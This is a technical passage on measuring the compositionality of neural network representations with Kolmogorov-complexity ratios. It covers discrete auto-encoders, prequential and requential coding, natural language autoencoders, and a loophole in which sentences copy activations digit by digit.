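The new definition requires a way of cutting up the object but, unlike C(Z), has no sentences or semantics function. Because its scores are in bits, they tend to be higher for larger objects, so both experiments divided them by the size of the joined piece.

The two definitions agree about pure noise. Sentences don't shorten the description of a table of independent random numbers, so C(Z) is 1. The same simple distribution is the best model of the parts and the whole, so there is no novel structure either. The definitions differ when a structured table contains noise. In the default synthetic data, noise keeps C(Z) down to 1.41. The new score counts only the bits in the models, so noise lowers it only by hiding patterns or making it pointless to store them precisely.

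The definitions disagree about lookup tables. Suppose two sets of pictures each show all 10,000 combinations of the earlier 100 objects and 100 backgrounds once, and a model has to store any vector it reuses. If a layer gives every combination its own random vector, no vector occurs twice within either set, so neither set's model stores any. In the joined data every vector occurs twice, so the model of the joined data stores all 10,000, and the score is 81.9 million bits. If the layer instead adds an object vector to a background vector, all 200 part vectors can already be found from either set, and joining the sets scores about zero.

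The additive layer does have novel structure at earlier joins, within each set, but its part vectors take only 1.64 million bits. The new definition counts every bit of a new model, so a long list of unrelated entries raises the score, although the same list lowers C(Z). A high score under the new definition therefore doesn't show that a representation has a simple rule for combining its parts. Elmoznino and colleagues have so far applied the new definition only to strings and images, not to the activations of a network.

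## Finding the discrete parts of a continuous representation

To calculate C(Z) for a real layer, we need the sentences from the shortest description of its activations. Elmoznino and colleagues did not try to find them, but in an appendix they outline a method that trains a neural network instead of searching through all possible programs.

### A discrete auto-encoder

An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed code. In this case the input is one row of Z and the code is a sentence. Three components learn together:

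- The encoder, e, turns a row z into a sentence, w = e(z).
- The prior, p_w, assigns a probability to the sentence. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest a causal Transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it, as language models do.
- The decoder, f, turns the sentence into a mean and a standard deviation for the numbers in the row.

Training minimizes the sum, over all rows, of

−log p_w(e(z)) − log N(z; f(e(z)))

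The first term is the number of bits in the sentence, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct the decoder's errors. The encoder can be any size, because the program that prints Z already contains the sentences and doesn't have to include the encoder.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss covers the sentences and the errors, two of the four terms in K(Z). It omits K(p_w) and K(f), the lengths of the prior and the semantics function.

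Without those terms, the wrong program can have the lowest loss. In the default synthetic data, which has 1,000 rows, the auto-encoder could give every row its own one-word sentence and let the decoder memorize all the rows. Each word would take about 10 bits and there would be no errors to correct, so the loss would be about 10,000 bits. The program that generated the data has a loss of about 182,700 bits. Counting the decoder reverses the order, because the memorized rows take 556,000 bits and the word vectors only 348. The totals are then about 566,000 and 183,000 bits. (These figures follow from the paper's settings but do not appear in it.)

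*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) makes a similar argument about messages between two networks. A random assignment of messages to inputs can be efficient and still distinguish the inputs, so the framework adds a separate pressure for compressibility.

Elmoznino and colleagues offer two ways to keep the prior and the decoder simple. One is to hope that ordinary training finds simple solutions. The other is to encourage simplicity with small architectures, penalties on large weights, modular designs, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or periodic resetting of the weights. These measures don't count bits directly, so someone has to choose their strength. The decoder can memorize rows if they are too weak and miss real structure if they are too strong.

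After training, the authors would estimate the two missing terms by prequential coding, which adds up a model's prediction errors as it learns from more and more data. This could reveal that a decoder has memorized the rows, but it wouldn't fix the sentences. It would be sensible to train many auto-encoders and keep the one with the smallest total. If the estimates are valid code lengths, each total is an upper bound on K(Z), so the totals can be compared. The same reasoning wouldn't justify choosing the auto-encoder with the highest C(Z).

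### Three ways to train it

Networks learn by gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. A small change in the encoder's weights usually leaves every token unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change switches a token, and the loss jumps. Elmoznino and colleagues consider three methods, which deal with this problem in different ways.

The most popular method is the vector-quantized variational auto-encoder, or VQ-VAE. Its codebook is a list of vectors, one per token. The encoder produces a vector for each position in the sentence, and the nearest codebook entry determines the token. This rounding step has no useful gradient, so a common workaround is to update the encoder as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradients are approximate, and training is often unstable.

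The codebook can also collapse to a few entries, because entries that are never the nearest receive no updates from reconstruction and remain unused. If only one entry is used, the sentences take no bits and C(Z) is 1. A failed training run can therefore produce the same score as a representation that has no parts.

*TRACE* (2026), a system that detects and edits harmful responses from language models, counters collapse with an extra loss that discourages reliance on a few entries. This suits its purpose but would distort C(Z), because using all the entries equally often maximizes the average number of bits per token. The shortest description uses some tokens more than others if that saves bits.

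VQ-VAEs also usually learn the prior only after the codebook is finished, so the encoder is trained to choose sentences that allow accurate reconstruction, regardless of how many bits they take. Some researchers have trained the prior together with the rest of the model, as C(Z) requires.

Simplicial embeddings let the encoder blend words at the start of training instead of choosing one. At each position, the encoder gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The decoder receives the weighted average of the word vectors. In a vocabulary of two words that score 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 0.1 the first word has more than 99.99% of the weight. Lowering the temperature during training therefore gradually turns the blend into a single word.

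This makes the encoder and decoder easier to train, although very low temperatures can cause numerical problems. The prior is harder to train because it should assign probabilities to words, but the encoder produces blends of words. Rounding the blends before they reach the prior brings back the approximate gradients. The prior could instead work with blends directly, but the proportions in a blend can carry information that a single word cannot, so the loss doesn't give the length of a real sentence until the temperature is close to zero.

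Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an object step by step and learn to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. Here the encoder would be a GFlowNet that writes sentences, and a sentence's reward would be its probability under the prior times the row's probability under the decoder. Training uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. First the GFlowNet learns to find good sentences for the current prior and decoder. Then the prior and decoder learn from those sentences. This requires no approximate gradients, but the encoder gets no gradient from the decoder, which makes learning harder.

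A GFlowNet samples good sentences, whereas C(Z) depends on the best one. With this reward, a sentence that shortens the description by one bit is only twice as likely to be sampled. If 1,000 sentences each give a description one bit longer than the best, the GFlowNet samples the best sentence about 0.2% of the time. Raising all the rewards to the 20th power would increase this to 99.9%, but nearly all sentences would then have almost no reward, so the GFlowNet would rarely find one it can learn from.

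### Different parts at the same length

Even a perfect search might not identify the parts. Suppose 1,000 pictures each show two lamps, which are red or blue at random. The left lamp's colour determines the first 32 numbers in that picture's row, and the right lamp's colour determines the last 32, with the usual noise. One vocabulary has words for both colours, as in "left red, right blue". Another has words for the left colour and for whether the right one is the same, as in "left red, different".

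Both vocabularies need two bits per picture and the same four stored vectors, so either description takes about 132,600 bits. The second also needs an instruction for working out the right lamp's colour. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the second description is about 0.04% longer, which is probably much less than the variation between two training runs.

The second vocabulary may even give a shorter description if we change the pictures so that the lamps match 90% of the time. Both vocabularies then need about 1.47 bits per picture, but the first needs a prior in which the right colour depends on the left, while the tokens of the second are independent. The shortest description could therefore use "same" and "different" as parts, even though the layer still has a separate block of numbers for each lamp.

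C(Z) is nearly the same for both vocabularies in this example, but it can differ between descriptions of equal length. Suppose the default synthetic data also had 64 yes-or-no properties, each of which moves one of the 64 numbers up or down by about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the noise. Naming a property takes one bit per row, and leaving it out also adds about one bit per row because the errors are larger. The total is about 247,000 bits in either case, but C(Z) is 1.90 if the sentences name all the properties and 1.27 if they name none.

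C(Z) lacks a tie-breaking rule like the one Elmoznino and colleagues later adopted for the Occam's razor model. One could choose the description with the fewest bits in its sentences, which would give 1.27 here. The rule would also have to cover near-ties, since details of the programming language can change a description's length by a few bits.

### Codes for the activations of language models

No one seems to have published a value of C(Z) for a trained network, or to have reported the obvious preliminary test of hiding the sentences of a synthetic table and checking whether the auto-encoder recovers them. For the default data, a successful run should find a description of about 183,000 bits with 16 independent words per row. Several recent systems fit discrete codes to activations, but each lacks something that C(Z) requires.

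*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains an encoder, a codebook and a decoder on the activations of a frozen language model. Each activation gets one code, so every "sentence" has a single word. Such a system can group similar activations, but it can't show how parts combine, because the decoder works from one codebook entry at a time.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses codes from one layer to reconstruct activations at a later layer. In film reviews, the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens with the first code, 91% come from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second come from positive ones. The paper takes this as evidence that the codes stand for concepts. This may be right, but each code combines a topic with an attitude. A compositional description would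 use separate tokens for "entertainment" and the attitude, and would reuse the attitude token with other words.

ConceptLM, from *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), comes closest to having both sentences and a prior. It averages the activations of neighbouring tokens, cuts the average vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook. Eight codebooks of 64 entries each, for example, store only 512 entries but can form about 280 trillion combinations. The model then learns to predict the codes of the next group of tokens. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model with the same kind of codebooks.

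The segments are fixed in advance, so this method can find separate parts only if they occupy separate segments. In the layer that adds one of 100 object vectors to one of 100 background vectors, every segment mixes both and could take 10,000 different values. The prior also differs from p_w because it predicts codes from earlier parts of the text, whereas C(Z) treats rows as independent and needs the probability of all the tokens that describe one row. Both systems use the codes to build a better language model rather than to measure an existing one. Elmoznino and colleagues similarly propose adding the auto-encoder's reconstruction error to a network's own training loss to make its representations more compositional.

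Other researchers have scored trained models without looking for the shortest description. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) cites the definition by Elmoznino and colleagues but tests only whether vectors are sums of a fixed set of components. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) bases its score on a model's behaviour and uses sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its first-order residual was lower for these directions than for randomly rotated coordinates in all 33 comparisons. But the residual usually fell in later layers for the random coordinates too, so part of that fall is unrelated to the dictionary.

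### Descriptions in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead uses ordinary language as the code. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in English, and another, shortened copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first copy learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error, and the second by ordinary regression. The descriptions account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

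Training was unstable when both copies started unchanged, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. A further penalty keeps the describing model close to its state after this first stage. This helps keep the descriptions readable, but unlike −log p_w, the penalty doesn't count the bits in a sentence.

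The method also does not count the bits in the decoder. If the errors are equally large in every unit, explaining 70% of the variance saves about 0.87 bits per number, or around 3,500 bits per activation in a layer of 4,000 units. A decoder with four billion weights, at only one bit each, would have to reconstruct more than a million activations before these savings exceeded its own length, even if the descriptions took no bits.

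These descriptions contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests them on attributes such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model Qwen3-8B usually identified the attributes more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

But very different descriptions can work almost equally well. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from sensible summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, yet a language model judge rated 7.6% of the first one's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

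The post offers two explanations, which have different consequences for C(Z). The first is that the decoder may rely mostly on a few accurate details. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and a version that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still explained 67% of the variance. If the first explanation is right, properly penalizing length would remove most of the false claims, and the two versions might converge on similar sentences. The second is that the false claims may follow a pattern that the decoder has learned to use. In that case, two vocabularies with different meanings can describe the same activations about equally well.

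Another experiment in the post supports the idea that pressure on length removes padding. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial summary. It disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and the space was useful for something else. The prior in C(Z) wouldn't remove it, because a sentence that appears in every description takes almost no bits to encode.

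*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is right about what the activation does. The same objection applies to the sentences in C(Z), which only have to identify rows in as few bits as possible.

Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change an activation and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on an activation whose description said that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and moved the original activation in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.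 Researchers could test tokens in the same way and discard those that have no effect. But this would not show which vocabulary is right for the two lamps, because every sentence in either vocabulary corresponds to a vector that the layer produces.

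## Prequential coding as a measure of how complex a learned mapping is

Training the auto-encoder leaves two lengths to estimate, K(p_w) and K(f). Both describe neural networks, and writing out the weights would take far too many bits. In one experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues train a small network to predict objects from two-word sentences. Their settings give it about 103,000 weights, which take 3.3 million bits at 32 bits each, while the list of 64 objects it has to predict takes only 384 bits.

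Prequential coding does not require sending the network's weights. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the approach in 1984, and its name is short for "predictive sequential". In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used it to show that deep networks can compress their training data well, even when the compressed size includes the description of the network.

### Sending the data and the model together

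Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the sentences W, and that the sender wants to transmit the rows of Z. They agree beforehand on an architecture, its initial weights and a training procedure, including the random seed. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first row with a code that needs no training, such as one that treats all possible rows as equally likely.
2. Both of them train the network on that row and its sentence. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with the same weights.
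3. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next row, given its sentence. The sender encodes the actual row with the matching code.
4. Both of them train the network on all the rows sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no rows are left.

The total is the prequential code length:

L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(zᵢ | wᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 rows. At the end the receiver has every row, and can train on all of them to obtain the final network without any further bits. The message therefore describes both the data and the model. Apart from the cost of stating the training procedure, this means that

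L_preq ≥ K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

If the code is close to the shortest one, we can estimate the length of the function by subtraction:

K(f) ≈ L_preq − K(Z|W, f)

If we plot the bits needed to send each row against the number of rows already sent, L_preq is the area under the curve. The part below the curve's final level is the number of bits needed to encode the rows given the final network, and the part above that level is the estimate of K(f). The upper part is small when the network learns quickly, so a function is simple in this sense if the network can learn it from few examples.

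### Sixty-four objects

Elmoznino and colleagues use 64 objects, each with two attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has eight possible values. Every object gets a two-word sentence from a vocabulary of eight words. The calculations below are for an idealized learner and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose the language is compositional, with the first word giving the colour and the second the shape, and that this structure is built into the learner but the meanings of the words are not. A word that the learner hasn't yet seen in a given position could stand for any of eight values, so encoding the attribute takes 3 bits. Once the learner has seen the word in that position, it can predict the attribute with certainty. There are eight words for each of the two positions, so the whole list takes 16 × 3 = 48 bits. If the objects come in random order, about 37 of these bits go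 to the first 10 objects and 46 to the first 20, which leaves about 2 bits for all the remaining objects.

Now suppose that every sentence stands for an arbitrary object. Earlier sentences don't help predict the next object, so each object takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the list takes 384 bits. With K(Z) = 384 bits, the language-system ratio Cᴸ(Z) is 8 for the compositional language and 1 for the arbitrary one.

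The final model of the compositional language makes no errors, so all 48 bits lie above the curve's final level. To add noise, suppose each object also has a third property, decided by a coin toss, that its sentence doesn't mention. Each object then takes one more bit, which raises the total to 112. The curve levels off at 1 bit per object, leaving 64 bits below the final level and the same 48 above it.

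This division assumes that the final model hasn't memorized the tosses. If it has, its loss on the training data is zero, and subtracting that loss attributes all 112 bits to the model. Both answers are defensible, since a network that has memorized 64 coin tosses does contain 64 more bits, but people call both of them K(f). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* subtracts the final network's loss on its training data, and notes that another recent measure, excess description length, subtracts the network's loss on a test set instead.

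### Blocks, stopping rules and online training

The exact procedure requires training the network once for every row, so researchers usually send the rows in blocks and train only between blocks. This makes the code longer, because the network learns nothing within a block. The table shows this effect for the idealized learner of the compositional language, averaged over random orders of the 64 objects.

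| Size of blocks | Training runs | Bits | Cᴸ(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 48 | 8.0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 6 | 65 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 73 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 3 | 107 | 3.6 |

The arbitrary language takes 384 bits whatever the block size, so large blocks make the two languages look more alike. Growing blocks work better than equal ones because most of the learning happens early. Marty and colleagues use exponentially growing blocks for this reason. Elmoznino and colleagues add 50 items at a time. At 6 bits each, the first 50 items take 300 bits before any training, more than six times what the whole compositional language takes when sent one object at a time.

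Each training run also needs a stopping point, because a large network that trains for too long on a few rows becomes overconfident, and a row to which it gives a probability of one in a million takes 20 bits to encode. Elmoznino and colleagues set aside 400 items to decide when to stop each run (early stopping). The receiver would need the same items to reproduce the networks, and sending them at 6 bits each would take 2,400 bits. The sender could instead state the number of passes through the data for each run. With a limit of 100 passes and about 55 runs, that takes roughly 370 bits, nearly as many as the list of objects. These amounts matter here because the dataset is small; they would be negligible for a large one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* avoids the problem by fixing the number of passes in advance, at between 40 and 200 depending on how much of the data the network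 has received.

Online versions keep training the same network instead of restarting. Elmoznino and colleagues point to one by Jörg Bornschein and colleagues (2022). In the simplest online version, the sender encodes each item just before the network trains on it, so the code length is the sum of the losses from a single ordinary training run. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses an intermediate version that has up to 40 blocks and keeps the network's weights between blocks, whereas Marty and colleagues start from new random weights every time. These different learning procedures can give different code lengths for the same data.

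### How far the bound can be from the truth

Elmoznino and colleagues say that L_preq is a tight bound in practice if the final model compresses the data well and the network can reach that model from little data. Neither condition involves the length of the shortest program, and an experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much L_preq can differ from that length.

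They trained language models to predict the behaviour of elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits, and a short program can apply it. The models received a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

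The loss quickly fell to its minimum for rule 15. For rule 54, it fell slowly and kept falling with more computation. For rule 30, it didn't fall at all, so the prequential code was about as long as a plain list of the outcomes. Yet the shortest program for rule 30 is hardly longer than the one for rule 15. The subtraction formula also gives rule 30 a model complexity of about zero, because the network learned nothing.

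A semantics function with a short program can therefore look arbitrary to a network. When K(Z) is known, as it is for the 64 objects, this can only lower the score, because L_preq is in the denominator of Cᴸ(Z). A high score is then stronger evidence than a low one, which may only mean that this particular network couldn't learn the mapping. (The network and its training procedure together play the part of the reference machine.)

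### A difference of two upper bounds

Finzi and colleagues point out a further problem with the estimate of K(f). The prequential code length is an upper bound on the complexity of the data and the model together, and the final network's loss is an upper bound on the complexity of the data given the model. The estimate subtracts the second from the first, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on K(f).

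Suppose the data and model together truly take 100 bits and the data given the model takes 60, so the model takes 40. If the two codes give 130 and 60 bits, the estimate for the model is 70, which is too high. If they give 110 and 90, the estimate is 20, which is too low. The estimate can even be negative. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, it was below zero for three of 99 image classifiers. Their weight penalties were so strong that they classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly, and each final network fitted the data worse than the earlier networks had predicted it.

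Calculating C(Z) does not require this subtraction. The denominator, K(f) + K(Z|W, f), is the quantity that L_preq bounds, and the same is true of K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) if the prior learns the sentences one at a time. The ratio is therefore

C(Z) ≈ 1 + L_preq(W) / L_preq(Z|W)

which contains only complete code lengths. Like any ratio of upper bounds, it can still be too high or too low, but it can't fall below 1. The subtraction matters only to anyone who wants to report the length of f separately from the errors.

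### Coding the model alone

Finzi and colleagues want to measure only the model's length. Their measure, epiplexity, is the length of the model in the shortest two-part description that a computer can use within a given time. They also object that the subtraction formula doesn't guarantee that any program of the estimated length would run in that time. They therefore recommend a method called requential coding for accurate estimates.

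Requential coding uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The sender trains the teacher on the real data. At each step, the sender draws an artificial example from the teacher's probability distribution and transmits it to the receiver, and both train their copies of the student on it. The receiver ends up with the trained student without ever seeing the real data or the teacher.

The saving is possible because any example with the right distribution will do. For example, if the teacher has learned that a coin shows heads 90% of the time, while the student still gives heads a probability of one half, sending a particular toss takes 1 bit. If both sides share a source of random numbers, the sender can instead use it to pick a suitable toss, which takes roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, here 0.53 bits. Once the student also gives heads a probability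 of 90%, the divergence is zero. A prequential code would still need 0.47 bits per toss, because it has to reproduce the actual sequence.

The length of the student is the sum over all training steps:

L_req ≈ Σ KL(teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ)

Each step also has an overhead of four bits plus a small logarithmic term. The method gives an explicit code for the student's weights, so the code's length is an upper bound on the student's complexity, but not on that of a network trained on the original data.

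Finzi and colleagues compared prequential and requential coding on four groups of datasets, which included cellular automata and natural data. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but the methods mostly agreed on which datasets led to more complex models, especially within a group. Requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long. They therefore recommend prequential estimates for rough rankings, but warn that the agreement isn't guaranteed. Requential coding would be a poor choice for data as small as the list of 64 objects, because 100 training steps would add at least 400 bits of overhead.

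### What the regret bounds

The regret, R, is the prequential code length, L_preq, minus the final network's loss on the training data. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that L_preq must contain a description of the network, because the receiver ends up with the network. A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* is meant to state exactly which description length the regret bounds.

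The theorem concerns a network with weights θ that predicts labels Y from inputs X. In the case of a language, the sentences are the inputs and the meanings are the labels. Imagine repeating the training many times with the same inputs, but with new labels drawn from their true distribution P each time. Some final weights will occur more often than others, and T(θ|X) is the probability of each. If the training itself involves no randomness, the theorem says that on average

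E[R] ≥ H(θ|X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q_preq)].

H(θ|X) is the entropy of the final weights, the average number of bits needed to identify them with the best code for T. The other term is the number of bits wasted because the network's successive predictions, Q_preq, differ from the true probabilities. If training is random, some of the entropy comes from the random seed rather than the labels. Subtracting that part leaves the mutual information between weights and labels.

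The theorem requires the final network to fit its training labels well enough:

Q_θ(Y|X) ≥ T(Y|X, θ)

The left side is the probability that the final network assigns to the training labels. The right side is the probability that those labels produced the weights θ, given the inputs, the weights and the training procedure. The proof writes the regret as log(Q_θ / Q_preq), replaces Q_θ with the smaller T(Y|X, θ), and uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the probability of the labels given the weights in terms of the probability of the weights given the labels.

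In the example with 64 objects, there are 2⁴⁸ languages of the kind that the idealized learner expects, since each of the 16 combinations of word and position can have any of eight meanings. If somebody picks one at random, the final model has an entropy of 48 bits and the learner wastes none, so the right side of the theorem is 48 + 0. If there is only one language, as with English, the entropy is zero because someone who knows P already knows what the final model will be. The learner then wastes 48 bits, and the right side is 0 + 48. The regret is 48 bits in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't bound K(f) for a fixed language, because it measures the weights with a code that assumes knowledge of how the labels are distributed, and that code takes no bits when the language is fixed.

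The condition on the fit is also stricter than it looks. The paper argues that it usually holds because many sets of labels lead to the same weights. This seems doubtful for deterministic training at full precision, where changing a single label will normally change some of the weights at least slightly. The weights then identify the labels almost uniquely, so the right side of the condition is close to 1. A network that gives each of 50,000 correct labels a probability of 0.999 fails this condition, because it gives all of them together a probability of only about 2⁻⁷². This matters little when the fit is good, because the same lower bound holds for L_preq without the condition, and L_preq differs from the regret by only 72 bits in this example.

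### Regret and test error

The paper also derives a bound on the test error from the regret, but for deterministic training this bound allows every test example to be wrong, whatever the regret. It has to hold for every way of dividing the examples into a training set and a test set, so it excludes only outcomes whose probability is less than one divided by the number of divisions. If a network labels every training example correctly and every test example wrongly, the probability that a random division would separate them this way is exactly one divided by that number, so the bound does not exclude this outcome.

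The researchers trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the depth, batch size and penalty on large weights. Among the networks that fitted their training data well, the regret per image correlated at 0.92 with the difference between test and training loss. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights correlated at only 0.25 with that difference.

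Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. The regret per image is the average loss on images the network hadn't yet seen, minus the final training loss. The quantity it predicts is the loss on test images, minus the same final training loss. The last block contains about an eighth of the images, and the network has trained on all the others by then, so its loss on that block is almost a test loss. The correlation confirms that the regret reflects how well a network predicts new data, but it isn't independent evidence that the regret measures the length of the model.

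### Which function the network learns

Marty and colleagues provide a better test, because they use prequential estimates to predict something that the estimates don't contain. Suppose that a network could use either of two features to predict labels. Model A takes L_A bits to describe and wastes d_A bits per label, while model B is longer but wastes less. With N labels, the totals are L_A + N d_A and L_B + N d_B, so the shorter description changes from A to B at

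N = (L_B − L_A) / (d_A − d_B).

The images show handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether the digit is at least 5. In one version, the colour of the digit agrees with the answer 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour needs an average of 0.81 bits to encode each label, while a perfect model of the shapes needs none. If the shape model took 5,000 more bits to describe than the colour model, it would give a shorter total code after about 6,200 images.

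In another version, 15% of the labels are wrong, so the shape alone leaves 0.61 bits per label unexplained. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contains one of 100 random patterns, and a network that has memorized them can combine the pattern with the colour to predict even the wrong labels. The theory predicts that networks will use the shape when data are limited and the patterns when they have more data.

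The researchers estimated the length of each model by training networks on data with all but one feature shuffled and calculating the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They then trained ordinary networks on the full images. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

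This is good evidence that the estimates capture what makes a function easy or hard for a given network to learn. It is weaker evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, since the same kind of network produced both the estimates and the behaviour they predict. When two features are present together, a network may simply prefer the one it learns faster separately.

The experiment also shows that K(f) depends on how much the network has learned, not just on the data. Marty and colleagues treat the network at each stage of the curve as a separate model, whose description length is the area above the loss at that stage. A network that has seen a few hundred digits may recognize only some simple shapes, so its description is shorter than that of a network that has learned the details of handwriting. Likewise, a prequential estimate for a semantics function measures the complexity of the function the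 network has learned from N sentences, which may be only a rough version of the language.

### Sensitivity to the network and the order of the data

Regret depends on both the data and the network. The best evidence of how much the network matters is the CIFAR-100 experiment in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. All 99 networks trained on the same 50,000 images, so their regret differed only because of depth (18 to 152 layers), weight penalty, dropout rate and chance. The differences were large enough to track the networks' test performance closely and to push three of the regret estimates below zero.

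None of these studies tested the effect of the optimizer by comparing two on the same data. Elmoznino and colleagues used Adam, Marty and colleagues used a variant called AdamW, and the work on image classifiers used stochastic gradient descent. Marty and colleagues averaged over 10 random samples for small training sets and 3 for larger ones, which reduces the effect of data order but does not measure it.

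For the idealized learner, the order of the data makes no difference when the sender transmits one object at a time, because every new word takes 3 bits whenever it appears. Order matters a lot when the sender transmits blocks of eight. The compositional language takes 48 bits if the first block contains every word once in each position. It takes 216 bits if all the sentences in each block begin with the same word, because the learner meets a new first word in every block and can't learn it until the block is over. Random orders average 73 bits. Researchers who use blocks should therefore shuffle the data and report the spread over several orders.

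Finzi and colleagues measured the effect of changing the order of the parts within each example. They trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. A short program can work out the position from the moves, but recovering the moves from the position is much harder. Given enough computation, the estimates of both the length of the model and the remaining randomness were higher when the position came first, although the games were the same. In Kolmogorov's theory, the order can change the total of the two by only a small amount. But writing the sentences backwards could change an estimate of K(p_w) that uses a prior that predicts each word from the words before it.

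## Where a lookup table can escape the penalty

A lookup table lowers C(Z) only if its bits count towards the denominator, K(f) + K(Z|W, f). The prior and the sentences count only towards the numerator, so a program that stores the table in either of them gets a higher score. The definition does not prevent this. The argument and the calculations below do not appear in the paper by Elmoznino and colleagues.

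### Sentences that copy the digits

Suppose a layer gives each of the 10,000 pairings of an object with a background its own unrelated vector, and we show it one picture of each pairing. In the obvious program, each sentence names the object and the background, and f stores the table of 81.9 million bits, so C(Z) is about 1. But a sentence can be any string of symbols from a finite vocabulary, so it can instead contain the vector itself, written out in digits. Then f only has to convert the digits into a vector. If that takes 200 bits of code, C(Z) is about 410,000.

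The paper's argument that discrete sentences can only approximate continuous activations doesn't rule this out, because a string of digits can reproduce a rounded activation exactly.

The same trick works for any table. Start with any program that has a prior p_w, sentences W and a semantics function f, and change three things:

- The new sentence for row n is the row zₙ written in digits.
- The new prior is the distribution of rows that the old program implies, p′(z) = Σ p_w(w) N(z; f(w)), where the sum runs over all possible sentences w.
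- The new function reads the digits and predicts a standard deviation so small that the rounded normal distribution gives the correct row a probability of almost 1.

The new error correction takes almost no bits, and the new function takes a constant number of bits, c₁. The new prior takes at most K(p_w) + K(f) + c₂ bits, because a short piece of code can compute it from the old prior and the old function. (The computation may be extremely slow, but Kolmogorov complexity sets no time limit.) That leaves the sentences. The sum in p′(zₙ) includes the term for the old sentence wₙ, so it is at least as large as that term, and therefore

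−log₂ p′(zₙ) ≤ −log₂ p_w(wₙ) − log₂ N(zₙ; f(wₙ)).

So each new sentence takes no more bits than the old sentence and its error correction combined. The whole program grows by at most c₁ + c₂ bits, while the denominator shrinks to c₁.

If we accept the new program, C(Z) is K(Z) divided by a constant, and the tables that are hardest to compress get the highest scores. The layer that adds an object vector to a background vector would score about 8,900, while the layer with unrelated vectors would score 410,000.

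### When copying gives the shortest program

C(Z) depends on the shortest program, so copying matters only if it is at least as short as the alternatives. For the default synthetic data, it is slightly longer. Each row lies much closer to its own word vectors than to any others, so only one term in the sum matters and the new sentences save no bits. The intended program is shorter by perhaps a few hundred bits out of 183,000, and C(Z) is 1.41. If copying were shorter by one bit, C(Z) would be over 900. Elmoznino and colleagues leave small constants out of their formulas, but here those constants determine which of the two scores applies.

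Copying is clearly shorter for some tables. Suppose the numbers in the 10,000 unrelated vectors are spread evenly over all 65,536 possible values. We could list them in the error correction, but the normal distribution used there doesn't fit evenly spread numbers and wastes about a quarter of a bit on each, or 1.3 million bits in all. We could also store them in f, but we would then need another 133,000 bits to record which vector belongs to which picture. Copying avoids both sets of extra bits.

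Copying also gives a shorter description for the mixture of 16 continuous factors. The intended sentences round each factor, and several neighbouring values would describe the same row almost equally well. Summing over them saves about a quarter of a bit per factor. With 16 factors and 1,000 rows, the saving is about 4,000 bits, probably much more than the extra code adds. The earlier score of 1.9 for this table therefore holds only if we rule out copying.

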